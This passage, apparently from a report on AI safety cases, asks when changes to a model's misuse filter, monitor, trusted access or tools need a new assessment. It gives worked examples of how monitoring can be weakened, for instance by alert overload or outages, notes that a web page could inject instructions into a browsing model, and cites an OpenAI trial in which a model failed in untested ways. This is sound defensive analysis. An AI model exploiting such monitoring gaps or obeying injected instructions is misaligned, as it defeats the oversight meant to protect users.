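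Suppose a developer runs a chat model that could help people break into computers. Its safety case counts a filter that stops 95 of 100 test attacks and a monitor whose alerts staff review within an hour. The developer exempts 200 vetted security companies from the filter. The model cannot browse the web or run code.

| Change | More harm, or worse? | New kind of failure? | New credit or method? | Result |
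|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter, which stops 98 of 100 attacks | No, if staff can handle the extra complaints | No | Yes, if the developer wants to count the improvement | Use it now, count it after an assessment |
| Looser filter, which stops 90 of 100 | Yes, twice as many attacks get through | No | No | Assess first |
| Trusted access for 2,000 companies | Yes, there are more accounts to steal or misuse | No | No | Assess first |
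| A web browser for the model | Probably | Yes, a web page could give the model instructions | Yes, the old tests covered only chat | Assess first |
| Monitor off for two hours | Yes, nobody reviews misuse within the hour | No | No | Assess first, unless the safety case already allows for it |

The stricter filter could weaken the monitor by overloading the staff who review its alerts. Suppose the filter also raises the number of harmless requests it blocks from 1,000 to 4,000 a day, and every affected user complains. The same staff handle these complaints and the monitor's 300 daily alerts, and they can deal with 2,000 cases a day in total. Their workload would rise from 1,300 cases a day to 4,300, so some alerts would wait much longer than an hour. The answer to question 2 would then be yes. The developer could avoid this by giving the alerts their own staff, much as a nuclear operator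 has to check that a worker assigned to a manual action is not also needed to fight fires.

Widening trusted access can increase risk without changing the model or the filter. If malicious users gain control of one account in 1,000 each year, 200 accounts would lead to one such case every five years on average, and 2,000 accounts to two a year. Buhl and colleagues define deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks, so on their definition a new group of users can be a new deployment. They also count applying safeguards as part of development, so a safety case in their sense covers more than the trained model.

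Of the five changes, switching off the monitor most clearly requires a new assessment when the safety case depends on it. But sometimes a developer has to switch it off, for example because a fault in the monitor is exposing users' private messages. The safety case could plan for this by allowing a two-hour outage if the developer blocks all hacking-related requests in the meantime. Blocking those requests would be a compensatory measure in the nuclear sense, and it would end when the monitor was working again. If the safety case never counted or assumed the monitor, the developer could switch it off without an assessment under the first question, though that might still be unwise.

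### Frequent updates and unexpected side effects

One objection to requiring a full assessment of every change is that AI developers change their mitigations too often. In the misuse case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer fixes weaknesses every 24 hours. If each fix had to wait a month for a full assessment, known weaknesses would stay open.

This is a good argument against assessing every change in full, but a much weaker one against screening. Answering four questions about a routine filter update might take a few minutes, and the developer could plan a range of updates in advance and set a test that each must pass. Developers may also have some of the records already. For models at the High level, OpenAI's security controls require staff to authorise, document and test changes to its systems before deploying them, and to have a way to reverse them. Those rules are about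 computer security, but a developer could add the screening questions to the same process.

The other objection is that nobody can reliably predict the side effects. An engineer can trace the pipes connected to a new valve, but retraining a filter may change how it responds to requests unrelated to the fix. Suppose the old filter missed 5 of 100 test attacks and the new one misses only 3, but the old one stopped all 3 of those. The new filter is better on average, but it has three new weaknesses, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

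Experience at OpenAI supports this objection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis with new tests and closer monitoring. Someone answering question 3 carefully before the trial might well have said no.

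The objection is a reason to test changes as well as answer questions about them. In the filter example, the developer would find the three new weaknesses by rerunning every old attack, but would not find weaknesses to attacks that nobody has tried. A "no" to question 3 is therefore more reliable for a small change to a filter than for a browser. The developer also needs to reassess after incidents and at fixed intervals, because attackers can make a filter less effective even if the developer changes nothing.

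Small changes can add up unnoticed if the developer compares each one only with the version before it. Ten updates that each let through one more attack in 200 might all count as minimal. Together they would raise the filter's miss rate from 5 to 10 per cent, the same as the looser filter in the table. To catch this, the developer has to compare each update with the filter tested for the last full assessment.
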